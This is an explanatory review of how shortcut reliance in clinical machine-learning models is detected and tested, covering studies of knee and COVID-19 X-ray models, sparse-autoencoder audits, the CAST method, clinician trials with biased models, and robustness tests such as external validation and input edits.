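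### When the model saw more than the experts

For a knee X-ray model published in 2021, departing from expert judgement seems to have been an advance. Radiologists grade osteoarthritis of the knee on the five-level Kellgren–Lawrence scale, which comes from decades-old studies of white British populations. Grades vary between readers, and a radiologist quoted in RSNA's *AI Boosts Accuracy and Interobserver Agreement of Knee Osteoarthritis Grading* considers this problem inherent in the scale. In the United States, Black patients report more knee pain than other patients with the same grade, so many researchers had looked for causes outside the knee, such as stress.

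The 2021 model is a neural network that was trained to predict the pain patients reported instead of the radiologists' grade. It was trained on 25,049 observations from 2,877 patients and tested on 1,295 others. On a 100-point scale, Black patients' pain scores were 10.6 points worse on average. Adjusting for the radiologists' grade reduced this gap to 9.7 points, or by 9%, while adjusting for the network's score reduced it to 6.1 points, or by 43%. This suggests that X-rays show sources of pain that the standard grade misses, although the network explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade.

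Here the network's ratings of knee severity differed from the radiologists', whereas the readmission study compared rankings of features. But ranking features would have raised the same difficulty here. The grade and other features that radiologists commonly measure accounted for 73% of the variation in the network's score, and the researchers could not identify what produced the rest. Radiologists asked to rank the features that matter could not have listed one that their profession had not recognised, so the network would have been marked down for relying on it.

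A model that relied on a shortcut could have looked the same. Dartmouth Health describes a study in which models seemed able to tell from knee X-rays whether a patient drank beer. Common sense is enough to reject that result, because a knee doesn't show whether someone drinks beer. It is little help with pain, because a real sign of damage and an accidental clue to the patient's race, income or clinic could both plausibly predict pain.

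The researchers had several ways to tell these possibilities apart at the time, some more informative than others. They retrained the network without any Black patients and found that it explained much less of the racial disparity than networks trained on equally large but diverse samples. They took this as a sign that diverse data had helped the network learn relevant features of the knee. But a network that had only learned to recognise race would also have needed Black patients in its training data, so this result does not rule out the shortcut. The network's score also predicted who would later be in severe pain, even after the researchers adjusted for current pain, but a score that reflected patients' income might do that too.

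Comparisons within groups gave better evidence. Among patients of the same race, or with similar income or education, the network predicted pain better than the radiologists' grade did, which it could not have done by recognising the group alone. The researchers covered parts of the image one at a time and found that the knee in question influenced the prediction most. They also found no sign that the network relied on image artefacts or on a cue specific to one of the study's clinics. But all the patients came from a single research project, and the researchers called for tests on independent populations.

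## Can auditing a model's explanations find the shortcuts that agreement scores miss?

The knee X-ray researchers' search for image artefacts and clinic-specific cues was a simple form of explanation-based audit, in which people inspect a model's explanations for signs of faulty reliance and then test what they suspect. For a readmission model, an audit might go like this:

1. Score the words in thousands of notes, keeping the sign of each effect.
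2. Group notes with similar explanations. Suppose that "care", "plan" and "reviewed" all score high in 300 of them.
3. Show the groups to people who know how the hospital writes its notes. A nurse from the heart ward recognises the phrase as part of the ward's template.
4. Delete the phrase from those notes and add it to similar notes that lack it. As a control, repeat this with an unrelated phrase of the same length.
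5. Measure how far the predictions move, and how well the model predicts when the phrase is no longer informative.

An agreement score compares the model with experts' opinions of a fixed list of words and reduces the result to one number. In an audit, experts see what the model appears to rely on and can respond to a single strange item, such as the word "expired", which XGBoost ranked first in the readmission study.

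Audits are also less affected by some errors in the importance scores. If a method wrongly gives a high score to a harmless phrase, the deletion experiment will show that the model doesn't rely on it. But if the method gives a low score to a phrase the model does use, nobody will think to test it.

The experts need to know how the records are produced as well as which facts matter medically. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model of intensive care deaths, built on MIMIC-III, that treated a visit from a priest as a strong sign the patient would soon die. Families often call a priest when a patient is dying, so the link makes sense, but it could fail at a hospital where priests visit everyone.

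### An early audit of COVID-19 X-ray models

In 2020, several groups reported neural networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. Many had taken their images of infected patients from one source and their other images from another, so any difference between the sources also predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained a network in the same way, using 408 COVID-19 images from publications and websites and 112,120 other images from one American hospital. Janizek calls this "worst-case confounding" (University of Washington's Allen School, 2021), because a model can succeed by recognising the dataset without learning anything about the disease.

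The first evidence of a problem came from an ordinary external test, in which the network lost half of its predictive performance on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain. Simpler models did not transfer any better. The loss remained when the researchers counted only Spanish patients whose X-rays had signs of COVID-19 that a radiologist could see, so it was not just because the Spanish cases were harder to see.

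DeGrave and colleagues then used explanations to find out what the network had learned. Heatmaps, which colour the regions that most affect a prediction, sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also arrows, the edges of the image and the letters that mark the patient's left or right side. Since a heatmap shows only where the network is sensitive, the researchers also trained image generators to make negative X-rays look positive, and the reverse. The generators changed the density of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but they also added or removed side markers and altered the image borders.

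Finally, the researchers edited the X-rays by hand. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, the marker typical of positive images raised the predicted odds of COVID-19. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving the shoulder region up to the top border, where it tended to lie in positive images, also raised the predicted odds. These experiments show that the network used both cues, but they did not measure how much of its accuracy depended on them.

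The audit also found a weakness in the external test. Patients' positions differed between positive and negative images in the Spanish data too, so a network that relied on position would have kept some of its accuracy there. DeGrave and colleagues reasonably conclude that only a minority of the network's performance came from real signs of COVID-19, but they did not measure the share directly.

Heatmaps have limits even in this favourable setting. *Counterfactual Diffusion Models Provide Interpretable Explanations of Artificial Intelligence Models in Pathology* (2026), which generates altered images of cancer tissue for similar audits, warns that confirmation bias can lead people who read heatmaps to overestimate a model. For example, someone who sees a highlighted lung may assume that the model has found the disease there. Heatmaps also have no particular region to mark when a cue belongs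 to the whole image. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* found such cues in COVIDx, a public COVID-19 dataset whose positive and negative images differed in sharpness and contrast.

### Naming the features inside a language model

Word scores similarly miss shortcuts based on writing style and formatting. Some newer audits therefore examine the model's activations, the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that learns to rebuild each list by adding a few directions from a dictionary of thousands. Each direction is an internal feature, which an auditor names after reading the passages where it is most active.

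The name an auditor gives a feature depends on the text the auditor reads. *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?* (Ahsan and Wallace, 2025) studied two versions of Gemma 2, a Google language model. A public catalogue described one internal feature as "references to vehicle maintenance and repairs", but in discharge notes it responded to heart valve replacements.

Ahsan and Wallace then searched for the internal feature that best predicted whether a patient was Black or white. Only 4.3% of the notes mentioned race, yet this feature reached an AUROC of 0.63 in the smaller model and 0.72 in the larger. It responded to "African American" and to conditions more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy. It also responded to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and imprisonment.

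The researchers tested whether the feature affected the models' answers by raising its activity while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays. The models had to state the patient's race, judge whether the patient might become belligerent and give their reasons. The share of "yes" answers about belligerence rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Raising a feature for white identity changed that share by −1 point in the smaller model and +9 in the larger. None of the reasons mentioned race, so someone who read only the reasons would have missed the cause.

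We can infer little about ordinary use from the size of this effect. Ahsan and Wallace chose how far to raise the feature partly by how many "yes" answers resulted, so the figures come from a deliberately strong intervention. The feature also responds to gunshot wounds and cocaine, so raising it may have changed more than the patient's apparent race.

Finding the feature was easier than correcting the bias. When the smaller model invented descriptions of patients who abused cocaine, 88% of the patients were Black. An instruction to avoid stereotypes lowered this to 64%, and setting the feature to zero lowered it to 46%. Setting the feature to zero worked less well on more realistic tasks that required reasoning about a patient's notes.

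### CAST: subtracting artefacts during training

Mu and Chen use internal features to change what a model learns. In the experiment on deaths after discharge, their method, CAST (Concept-guided Artifact Suppression Tuning), raised AUROC in five of eight configurations by suppressing artefacts. They first trained SAEs on 200,000 clinical notes. They then used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small Google language model, to describe each internal feature based on the ten passages in which it was most active and to assign it to a category such as clinical, formatting or de-identification.

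Gemini labelled every feature three times. CAST suppresses a feature only if it was labelled an artefact of formatting or de-identification all three times and never labelled as related to mortality. About half of the features labelled an artefact at least once met this condition. They included line breaks, list markers and the placeholders that replace names and dates.

For each token t, CAST replaces the activations hₜ with

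h̃ₜ = hₜ − Σⱼ zₜⱼ dⱼ

The sum runs over the suppressed features, zₜⱼ is the activation of feature j at that token, and dⱼ is the feature's direction in the dictionary. The layers above then learn to predict death from the altered activations. The rest of hₜ passes through unchanged, which preserves clinical information that the SAE missed, but also any artefacts it missed.

After training, a second formula estimates how much each internal feature contributes to the prediction for a note x:

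Aⱼ(x) = Σₜ zₜⱼ (∇ₜs(x) · dⱼ)

The model's raw score for death is s(x), and ∇ₜs(x) is its gradient with respect to the activations at token t. The product in brackets is the rate at which the score rises as the activations move along the feature's direction. If a feature is active at two tokens, with strengths 2 and 0.5, and the rates there are 0.1 and 0.2, its attribution is 2 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.3. Removing the feature should then lower the score by about 0.3. The score is in log-odds, so a predicted risk of 5% would fall to about 3.8%.

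The formula is an approximation because the gradient may change as the feature disappears. Mu and Chen checked it on 30 notes by removing about 180 features from each, one at a time, and rerunning the model. The estimated and exact effects had an average Spearman correlation of 0.976. The estimated sizes were less accurate, with an average error equal to 38% of the average effect. An auditor can therefore trust the ranking of the features more than the estimated sizes of their effects. The check did not test whether the features were named correctly.

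### What CAST gained, and where

The main task was to use 49,832 notes in MIMIC-IV to predict death within 30 days of discharge. About 1,830 of the notes preceded a death. The dataset leaves out patients who died in hospital or went to a hospice, so a model could not use a word like "expired" as a shortcut, as XGBoost may have done. Mu and Chen tested BioClinicalBERT, the language model from the readmission study, and Clinical-Longformer, which can read longer passages. They applied CAST at layer 8 or 11 of each model with two SAE designs, TopK and Matryoshka.

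The table compares CAST with ordinary fine-tuning. In each cell, the first number is the AUROC on MIMIC-IV test notes and the second is the AUROC of the same model on 42,548 notes from the older MIMIC-III.

| Model and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | CAST, TopK | CAST, Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioClinicalBERT, 11 | 0.8320 → 0.8260 | 0.8579 → 0.8415 | 0.8382 → 0.8317 |
| BioClinicalBERT, 8 | 0.8246 → 0.8033 | 0.8428 → 0.8275 | 0.8422 → 0.8137 |
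| Clinical-Longformer, 11 | 0.8666 → 0.8484 | 0.8740 → 0.8532 | 0.8641 → 0.8287 |
| Clinical-Longformer, 8 | 0.8556 → 0.8504 | 0.8523 → 0.8427 | 0.8531 → 0.8428 |

CAST helped BioClinicalBERT in every comparison, but it helped Clinical-Longformer in only one of four. On MIMIC-IV, four of the eight differences from ordinary fine-tuning were statistically significant improvements. The significance tests account for the limited number of test patients but not for variation between training runs, because every model used the same random seed.

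Results on other measures are mixed. With the usual cutoff of 0.5 for predicting death, CAST with the TopK design raised Clinical-Longformer's F1 score at layer 11 from 0.18 to 0.28. When each model used the cutoff that worked best on validation data, the scores were 0.33 without CAST and 0.34 with it. With these cutoffs, CAST had the higher F1 score in six of the eight comparisons, but none of these gains was statistically significant.

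CAST also improved the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, in seven of the eight comparisons. The best (lowest) score was 0.051. But only 3.6% of the test notes preceded a death, so giving every patient a risk of 3.6% would score better, at about 0.035. All the models greatly overstated the risk, probably because training gave extra weight to deaths. If so, CAST reduced an error that the training had largely created.

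Mu and Chen also tried deleting the visible artefacts from the notes before ordinary fine-tuning. For BioClinicalBERT at layer 11, this raised the AUROC to 0.8550, nearly matching the better CAST version. In the other three settings, it did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning. Two other methods, one that fed the SAE's features to a simple classifier and one that used them to constrain such a classifier, mostly did worse than CAST. Without training on the task, GPT-4, an old model by 2026, reached an F1 score of 0.3237, about the same as CAST's best result with the 0.5 cutoff (0.3233).

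All of these results come from one hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, although MIMIC-III and MIMIC-IV cover different periods and use different note templates. The SAEs had also been trained on 120,000 MIMIC-III records, though without their outcomes. Mu and Chen say that the MIMIC-III results are not a test of distribution shift, yet they cite them to support the claim that CAST finds more stable signals.

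The drops in AUROC from MIMIC-IV to MIMIC-III do not support the claim that CAST mainly removed cues that stop working on unfamiliar notes. If it had, AUROC should have fallen less with CAST than with ordinary fine-tuning, but it fell more in seven of the eight comparisons. The differences are small and each rests on a single training run, so they are not good evidence that CAST makes models less robust either.

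### A language model as the judge of artefacts

CAST uses Gemini's labels for the expert's part of an audit, and no clinician checked them. The labels from three Gemini runs agreed well on which features were artefacts (Fleiss' kappa of 0.75 to 0.81), but repeated runs of one model will share its mistakes.

Some of the published labels look doubtful. Mu and Chen's main list of features that raise the predicted risk of death includes "COPD exacerbation", a worsening of chronic lung disease. Its example passage in the appendix mentions a temperature above 101.5, worsening pain and drainage, which reads like the standard instructions on when to call the hospital after surgery. If so, a template phrase was not suppressed because Gemini gave it a medical name.

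The appendix also lists a feature that responds to a "soft" abdomen, a normal examination finding, but raised the predicted risk more than any feature in the main list. Another feature that raised the predicted risk responds to signs that the patient has improved. There may be good reasons for both effects, since a feature's effect depends on the other information the model uses, but a clinician reading the list would want them investigated. CAST makes this possible by producing the list, although its automatic labels did not catch the problem.

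Suppression can also remove useful information, since the number of placeholders in a note may reflect the length of the stay. Mu and Chen recommend that experts review the suppressed features and researchers test the effects on patient subgroups before any clinical use.

### Correcting predictions without naming the cue

Sakib and colleagues propose a way to correct a clinical classifier without identifying what misled it. Their method, Trajectory-Guided Steering, measures how strongly the model favors "yes" over "no" at each layer by subtracting the score for "no" from the score for "yes". It then compares this margin at an early layer with the margin at the last layer.

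If the margin keeps its sign and grows by more than a set amount, the method pushes the answer towards the early preference. If the early margin favours "yes" and hardly grows, the method pushes towards "no". In all other cases, including those where the sign changes, it leaves the prediction unchanged. The size of the push is 2α times the early margin, where α sets the strength. For example, if α is 0.5 and the early margin is 2, the method adds 2 to the margin of the final answer when the last margin is 5, and subtracts 2 when the last margin is 2.2.

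On the 16 diseases for which changing one gender word often changed the answer, Trajectory-Guided Steering corrected 17.7% of Llama 3.1 8B's errors and made 1.3% of its correct answers wrong. Asking the model to reason step by step corrected 35.7% of the errors but made 47.5% of the correct answers wrong. On the same notes, Trajectory-Guided Steering gained 146 correct answers overall, compared with 3 and 19 for two earlier steering methods, which require matched examples that differ only in the suspected cue.

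The method also made the answers depend less on gender. The share of answers that changed when the gender word was changed fell from 25.1% to 21.5% overall and from 53.5% to 38.0% for hypertension, though it rose by more than three percentage points for two other diseases. The method corrected 19.8% of the errors that disappeared when the gender word was changed, but only 4.9% of the errors that occurred with either word.

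Unlike CAST, Trajectory-Guided Steering can reduce reliance on a cue that nobody has thought of. But it doesn't identify gender as the problem, and more than a fifth of the answers still changed when the gender word did. A hospital would need an audit or a direct test to learn which patients remain at risk of a wrong answer.

### When the auditor doesn't know what to look for

DeGrave and colleagues had good reason to suspect side markers and borders because they knew that their positive and negative images came from different sources. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, investigated what happens without such a suspicion. They added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to one class of training images, using hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They counted a model as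 reliant on the cue only if adding it to other images switched more than 85% of the predictions to that class.

When the test images contained the tag, heatmaps usually highlighted it for models that relied on it. The blur was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. Heatmaps also often highlighted the tag for models that ignored it. In an audit, the deletion experiment would catch these false alarms, but it would take extra work.

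An auditor who doesn't know about the tag may look only at images without it. Adebayo and colleagues used such images to compare heatmaps from models that relied on the tag with heatmaps from normal models. They used a measure of visual similarity that gives identical images a score of 1. For hand X-rays, three of the four heatmap methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, and the fourth scored 0.75. The researchers concluded that the heatmaps would not reveal the fault. But by their own rule of thumb, scores of 0.2 to 0.4 mean weak similarity, so the heatmaps from three of the methods did differ. An auditor could not tell whether such a difference came from a fault or just from training the two models separately.

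They then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend using a dog-breed classifier. Participants answered on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"), and some were warned about possible spurious cues. The table gives the median answers.

| Explanation shown | Normal model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Reliant model, no warning | Reliant model, warning |
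|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Importance of named concepts | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, explanations helped somewhat, lowering the median for the reliant model from 4 to 3, but no group rejected it. Only people who received both a warning and scores for named concepts rejected the model. Someone must choose those concepts in advance, so the scores could expose the tag only if "tag" was on the list. A comparison with clinicians' scores for 49 words has the same limitation.

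Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information than people use. They first showed that the similarity measure is hard to interpret, since heatmaps of random noise scored 0.996 on the comparison without the cue, almost the same as heatmaps designed to be ideal (0.991). They proposed a different test, in which a classifier predicts from a single explanation whether the model relies on a spurious cue. Random guessing would give an accuracy of 0.5.

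For each planted cue, the researchers trained 100 models that relied on it and 100 that did not, and kept 30 of each to test a classifier that judged from a model's explanations whether it relied on the cue. On images of simple shapes, the classifier was right 80% of the time using heatmaps when the cue was a small square, and 72% when it was noise spread over the whole image. Using lists of the most influential training images, it was right 89% and 80% of the time. When the image contained no square and belonged to a class that had never been paired with one, the classifier was still right 86% of the time using the lists, compared with 59% using heatmaps.

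Cardozo and colleagues therefore suggest building tools that extract this information for the user. But their classifier was trained on 140 models labeled by whether they relied on the cue, while the people in the dog-breed study had no prior experience with it. A hospital auditing one readmission model has no such set of labeled models. If it knew which cue to plant in models to create one, it could test its own model for that cue directly.

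### Clinicians and deliberately biased models

Even a clear explanation is useful only if people act on it. In a randomised trial published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and others asked 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease had caused patients' acute respiratory failure. Each clinician saw some cases without AI, three with predictions from a standard model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. According to The Hospitalist, 226 clinicians also received explanations with the predictions and 231 did not.

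The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes models with crude biases. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over, and its heatmaps highlighted bones, which show a patient's age, instead of the lungs. A clinician who understood the heatmap had good reason to ignore the prediction.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The standard model raised it by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and by 4.4 with them. The biased models lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and by 9.1 with them, so heatmaps reduced the loss by about 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The trial did not show that explanations protect clinicians from a biased model, but it also did not rule out a benefit large enough to reverse more than half of the loss.

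The clinicians' task was also very different from an audit. They diagnosed one patient at a time and saw only three biased predictions, so they had little chance to notice that the heatmaps highlighted the same bones in many elderly patients. They could not change the image to see how the prediction changed. An auditor with hundreds of grouped heatmaps might have found the age bias quickly. The trial is strong evidence against a different plan, which is to rely on clinicians to catch a deployed model's errors from the explanation beside each prediction.

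Newer research on explanations at the point of care has not reversed this result. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also had heatmaps. The last increase was not significant. The three conditions came one after another, so practice may account for some of the improvement.

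The review rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias. One of them randomly assigned 118 people to different kinds of explanation. Altered images, which show what would have changed the prediction, produced better understanding, more trust and more satisfaction than two kinds of heatmap. The participants were not medical experts, however, and more trust is not always desirable, since the clinicians in Jabbour's trial would have done better to trust the biased models less.

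## How can robustness be tested directly, and what can expert agreement add?

Word rankings and audits help developers guess how a model will behave on unfamiliar data, but they can also test this directly. Developers can run the model on patients from another hospital or a later year, or edit its inputs and check whether the answers change when they should. They can also build a test set in which a suspected cue no longer predicts the outcome. These tests take more work than asking three clinicians to score a list of words, so expert agreement would be useful if it predicted the test results or helped developers decide what to test.

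### Other hospitals and later years

Testing on later patients from the same hospital is the easiest kind of external validation, because the hospital already has the records and outcomes. A model can still score considerably lower on these patients. NYUTron, a readmission model from New York, had an AUROC of 0.841 on notes from the same period as its training data and 0.802 on notes from the following months. When Jiang and colleagues ran it live in early 2022, its AUROC was 0.787.

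Testing a model at a second hospital changes the patients, the equipment and the record-keeping at once. In *Toward generalizable and interpretable machine learning models in healthcare*, Bohlen, Rosenberger and colleagues (2026) trained six kinds of model on intensive care records from Dresden and Boston and tested each on both. The table gives the smallest and largest loss of AUROC among the six, in points out of 100.

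| Outcome | Trained in Dresden, tested in Boston | Trained in Boston, tested in Dresden |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 6.5 to 11.5 | 6.1 to 10.2 |
| Length of stay | 0.8 to 8.9 | 15.0 to 20.1 |
| Readmission to intensive care | 1.2 to 9.6 | 4.3 to 9.2 |

For predicting length of stay, the direction of transfer mattered more than the kind of model, perhaps because the two hospitals differ in how they decide when a patient can leave. A model's success at one new hospital is therefore limited evidence that it will succeed at another.

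Bohlen and colleagues also found that models trained in Boston predicted a higher risk of death when albumin (a blood protein) was low, as medical research would suggest, while models trained in Dresden predicted a lower risk. A clinician who ranked albumin as important could agree with both. Simple and complex models trained at the same hospital mostly agreed on the direction of each effect, but the complex ones lost more performance in transfer. For readmission, logistic regression trained in Boston lost 4.3 points in Dresden and XGBoost lost 9.2. Bohlen and colleagues infer that the complex models also used subtle local patterns that charts of single features do not show. If so, two models could agree equally well with clinicians and still transfer very differently. Simplicity isn't a dependable proxy for robustness either, since the more complex model transferred better in the two-model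 readmission study.

An external test shows how well a model works at one place, but not why. It can also fail to detect a model's reliance on a cue that both places share, as partly happened with the Spanish X-rays in the COVID-19 audit. External tests also need many recorded outcomes. With 1,000 patients, 100 of them readmitted, the 95% margin of error for an AUROC of 0.65 is about ±0.06 by a standard approximation, which is twice the difference between the two readmission models in New York.

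A hospital with enough outcomes for a precise test may not need the outside model. When Bohlen and colleagues predicted deaths in Dresden, adding 55,832 Boston patients to the training data stopped helping logistic regression once the data included about 500 Dresden patients, and stopped helping XGBoost at about 4,250.

The amount of local data also affects how large a transfer loss appears. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested readmission models on Boston notes after training them on notes from either Boston or New York. A language model built on clinical notes did 1.2 points worse when trained on the New York notes instead of the Boston ones. Llama-3.2-1B, a general model, did 2.5 points better with the New York notes, probably because far more labelled notes were available from there.

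### Edits that should not change the answer

An edit test needs no data from a second hospital and often no outcome data. The tester changes a clinically irrelevant detail and counts how often the model's answer changes. In *The Medium is the Message* (2025), Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues applied nine such edits to 61 questions from cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit. They asked GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and the medical model Palmyra-Med whether each patient should manage at home, see a clinician, or have a test or referral.

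The models' output is partly random, so an answer can change even when the text stays the same. Gourabathina and colleagues therefore reran the unedited messages and subtracted the rate at which those answers changed. The table gives the remaining increases in percentage points, averaged over the four models. The last column counts only cases where the edit led a model to recommend managing at home and clinicians disagreed.

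| Edit | Home-care answer changed | Visit answer changed | Test or referral answer changed | Wrongly told to manage at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
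| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 | 2.9 |

Extra spaces also led to about 7 points more errors for female patients than for male patients. In a second experiment, on diagnosing 1,333 written cases, seven of the edits each lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points. These edits were very different but caused similar drops, so something common to all the edited runs may explain part of the effect.

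The test assumes that the edit is irrelevant. Extra spaces surely are, but changes of tone and gender may not be, because a language model made them and a more dramatic message might reasonably worry a doctor. Showing the same edits to people is a partial check. In *The MedPerturb Dataset*, Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues (2025) gave the edited cases to 36 medical students and found that changes of gender and style affected language models more than the students. But the students' answers changed more than the models' when an AI-written conversation or summary replaced the original case. These versions may have left out clinical details, so the students may have been right to change their answers.

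The 2026 comparison by Gourabathina and colleagues used ten physicians instead of students. Even when the physicians' majority answer stayed the same, DeepSeek-R1-32B's accuracy on whether a patient needed a test or referral fell by 19.5 points. The researchers caution that an unchanged yes-or-no answer does not prove that the two texts are clinically equivalent. The typical error also differed between the studies. In the 2025 study, the edits mostly reduced recommended care, while in the 2026 study, most models recommended too much care and the edits often made this worse. A hospital would have to test its own model to know which error to expect.

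Other recent tests add distracting or contradictory material. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) inserted repeated evidence, irrelevant text or paraphrases into medical cases, and the models' final diagnoses changed in 8.3% to 31.7% of them. A supporting program developed for the study reduced this to 1.1% to 3.8%, so some of the instability can be corrected without replacing the model.

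*Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy* (Shen, Wu and Yu, 2026) added patient statements that contradicted objective findings, such as a denial of drinking despite laboratory signs of alcohol damage. GPT-5 reversed 27% of its correct judgements and DeepSeek 6%, though the test had only 40 cases. Medical fine-tuning raised a small Qwen model's reversal rate from 27% to 50%.

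A compressed version of a larger Qwen model reversed only 5%, but it scored poorly on a separate test of extracting information from noisy text. Shen and colleagues conclude that its stability was false. That conclusion goes too far, because the model also got 39 of 40 urgency judgements right and rarely reversed them, and the extraction score penalises long-winded answers. They are right, though, that a model that ignores its input will never change its answer.

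### Edits that should change the answer

The opposite kind of edit, one that changes the correct answer, catches a model that ignores its input. In *The Illusion of Readiness*, Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025) replaced the image in each of 40 medical questions with one that made a previously wrong option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 80.8% to 47.5%. Some of the new images may have been harder to read, so shortcuts may not explain the whole drop.

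They also removed the images from 175 questions that clinicians said nobody could answer without them. GPT-5 still got 37.7% right, compared with 20% for random guessing among five options. Shuffling the options lowered its score to 32.0%, which suggests that the model had partly relied on their order. GPT-4o scored 3.4% because it usually declined to answer, which was the sensible response.

Robustness can also be tested without artificial edits, using pairs of similar patients with different diagnoses. In *SUP-MIMIC* (2026), GPT-4o scored 0.68 on single cases from such pairs but 0.37 on a pairwise score. If a pair counts only when both answers are right, independent errors would have produced a pairwise score of about 0.68², or 0.46. The lower score suggests that the model tended to give both patients the same answer.

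These tests require someone to know the new correct answer, and the edit must not make the question harder in other ways. *Evaluating GPT-5 as a Multimodal Clinical Reasoner* (2026) cites an experiment in which "None of the other answers" replaced the correct option, and GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 48.5%. The model may have relied on familiar answers, but ruling out every option is also harder than recognising the right one. For readmission, nobody can know whether the patient would have returned if the edited details had been true. A tester can only check whether the prediction changes in the right direction, for instance that adding "new metastasis" raises the predicted risk and adding "no metastasis" does not.

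### Test sets that break a suspected link

If a developer suspects that a model relies on a particular cue, existing records may be enough to test it. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients were readmitted, and that the template phrase "care plan reviewed" appears in the notes of 80 of them and 80 of the other 800 patients. A model that used only this phrase would have an AUROC of 0.65. The developer keeps all 200 notes from readmitted patients, the 80 other notes with the phrase, and a random 120 of the 720 without it. The phrase now appears in 40% of both groups, and the same model's AUROC drops to 0.5.

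*Accuracy on the wrong line* uses a test of this kind on images of digits, whose colour predicts the label less well in testing than in training. Such a test shows directly what happens when the link between a particular cue and the label weakens. It cannot detect cues that nobody has named, or show whether the link will weaken at a real hospital.

Balancing the phrase also changes the mix of patients. If the phrase comes from the heart ward, the new test set has a larger share of heart patients among those who were not readmitted, which may make outcomes harder to predict. The developer can check this by training a second model without the phrase. If that model's AUROC falls as much as the first model's on the balanced set, the patient mix caused the drop.

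### What the original test score already predicts

To be useful, expert agreement must improve on predictions developers can already make from a model's score on the original test data. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models and compared their accuracy on original and new data. For many shifts, the relationship between the two was nearly linear after the accuracies were rescaled. The original score accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the new score across 1,060 models tested on a newly collected version of a common photograph dataset, and 98.4% across 162 models tested on satellite images from later years. In both cases, expert agreement could explain almost none of the variation beyond what the original score already explains.

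Hospital data gave a very different result. Models that detected tumours in tissue slides with 95% accuracy on the original data ranged from about 50% to 95% at a new hospital, which stained and imaged its slides differently. A proxy that could sort these models by robustness would be very useful.

The relation can even reverse, as it did in the experiments with coloured digits when many training labels were wrong. Readmission labels also contain errors, because one hospital's records miss patients who are readmitted elsewhere. In a related experiment with satellite images, the normal relation held when training stopped before the models had fitted the wrong labels.

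A proxy must therefore add to what the original score predicts. The partial correlation measures this by removing the original score's influence from both quantities:

r_AN·O = (r_AN − r_AO r_NO) / √((1 − r_AO²)(1 − r_NO²))

Suppose agreement with clinicians correlates at 0.5 with performance on new data and at 0.6 with performance on the original data, and the two kinds of performance correlate at 0.8. The partial correlation between agreement and new performance, controlling for original performance, is (0.5 − 0.48) / 0.48, or about 0.04. Agreement looks like a moderately good predictor on its own, but it adds almost nothing to what original performance already predicts.

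### A study that could validate expert agreement

A proper validation would compare dozens of models of the same type, trained on the same task with different random seeds, settings and samples of the training data. If the types were mixed, word order and pretraining could explain the result, as they could in the two-model comparison. The researchers would fix the word list, the clinicians' ranking, the attribution method and the main analysis before seeing any results from new hospitals. The clinicians should come from hospitals outside the test, so that they cannot supply knowledge of local practice.

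The main result would be the partial correlation between agreement and AUROC at each new hospital. Several hospitals are necessary because adding models makes the estimate more precise only for the hospitals tested. Training a model locally at each hospital would show how predictable that hospital's outcomes are.

Fisher's transformation gives the number of models needed. It converts a correlation r into z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)), whose sampling error has a standard deviation of about 1/√(n − 3) for n models. A two-sided 5% test requires an estimate 1.960 standard deviations from zero. An 80% chance of reaching that threshold requires the true value to lie another 0.842 beyond it, so:

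n = 3 + ((1.960 + 0.842) / z)²

| True correlation | z | Calculation | Models needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.549 | 3 + 5.10² | about 29 |
| 0.3 | 0.310 | 3 + 9.05² | about 85 |

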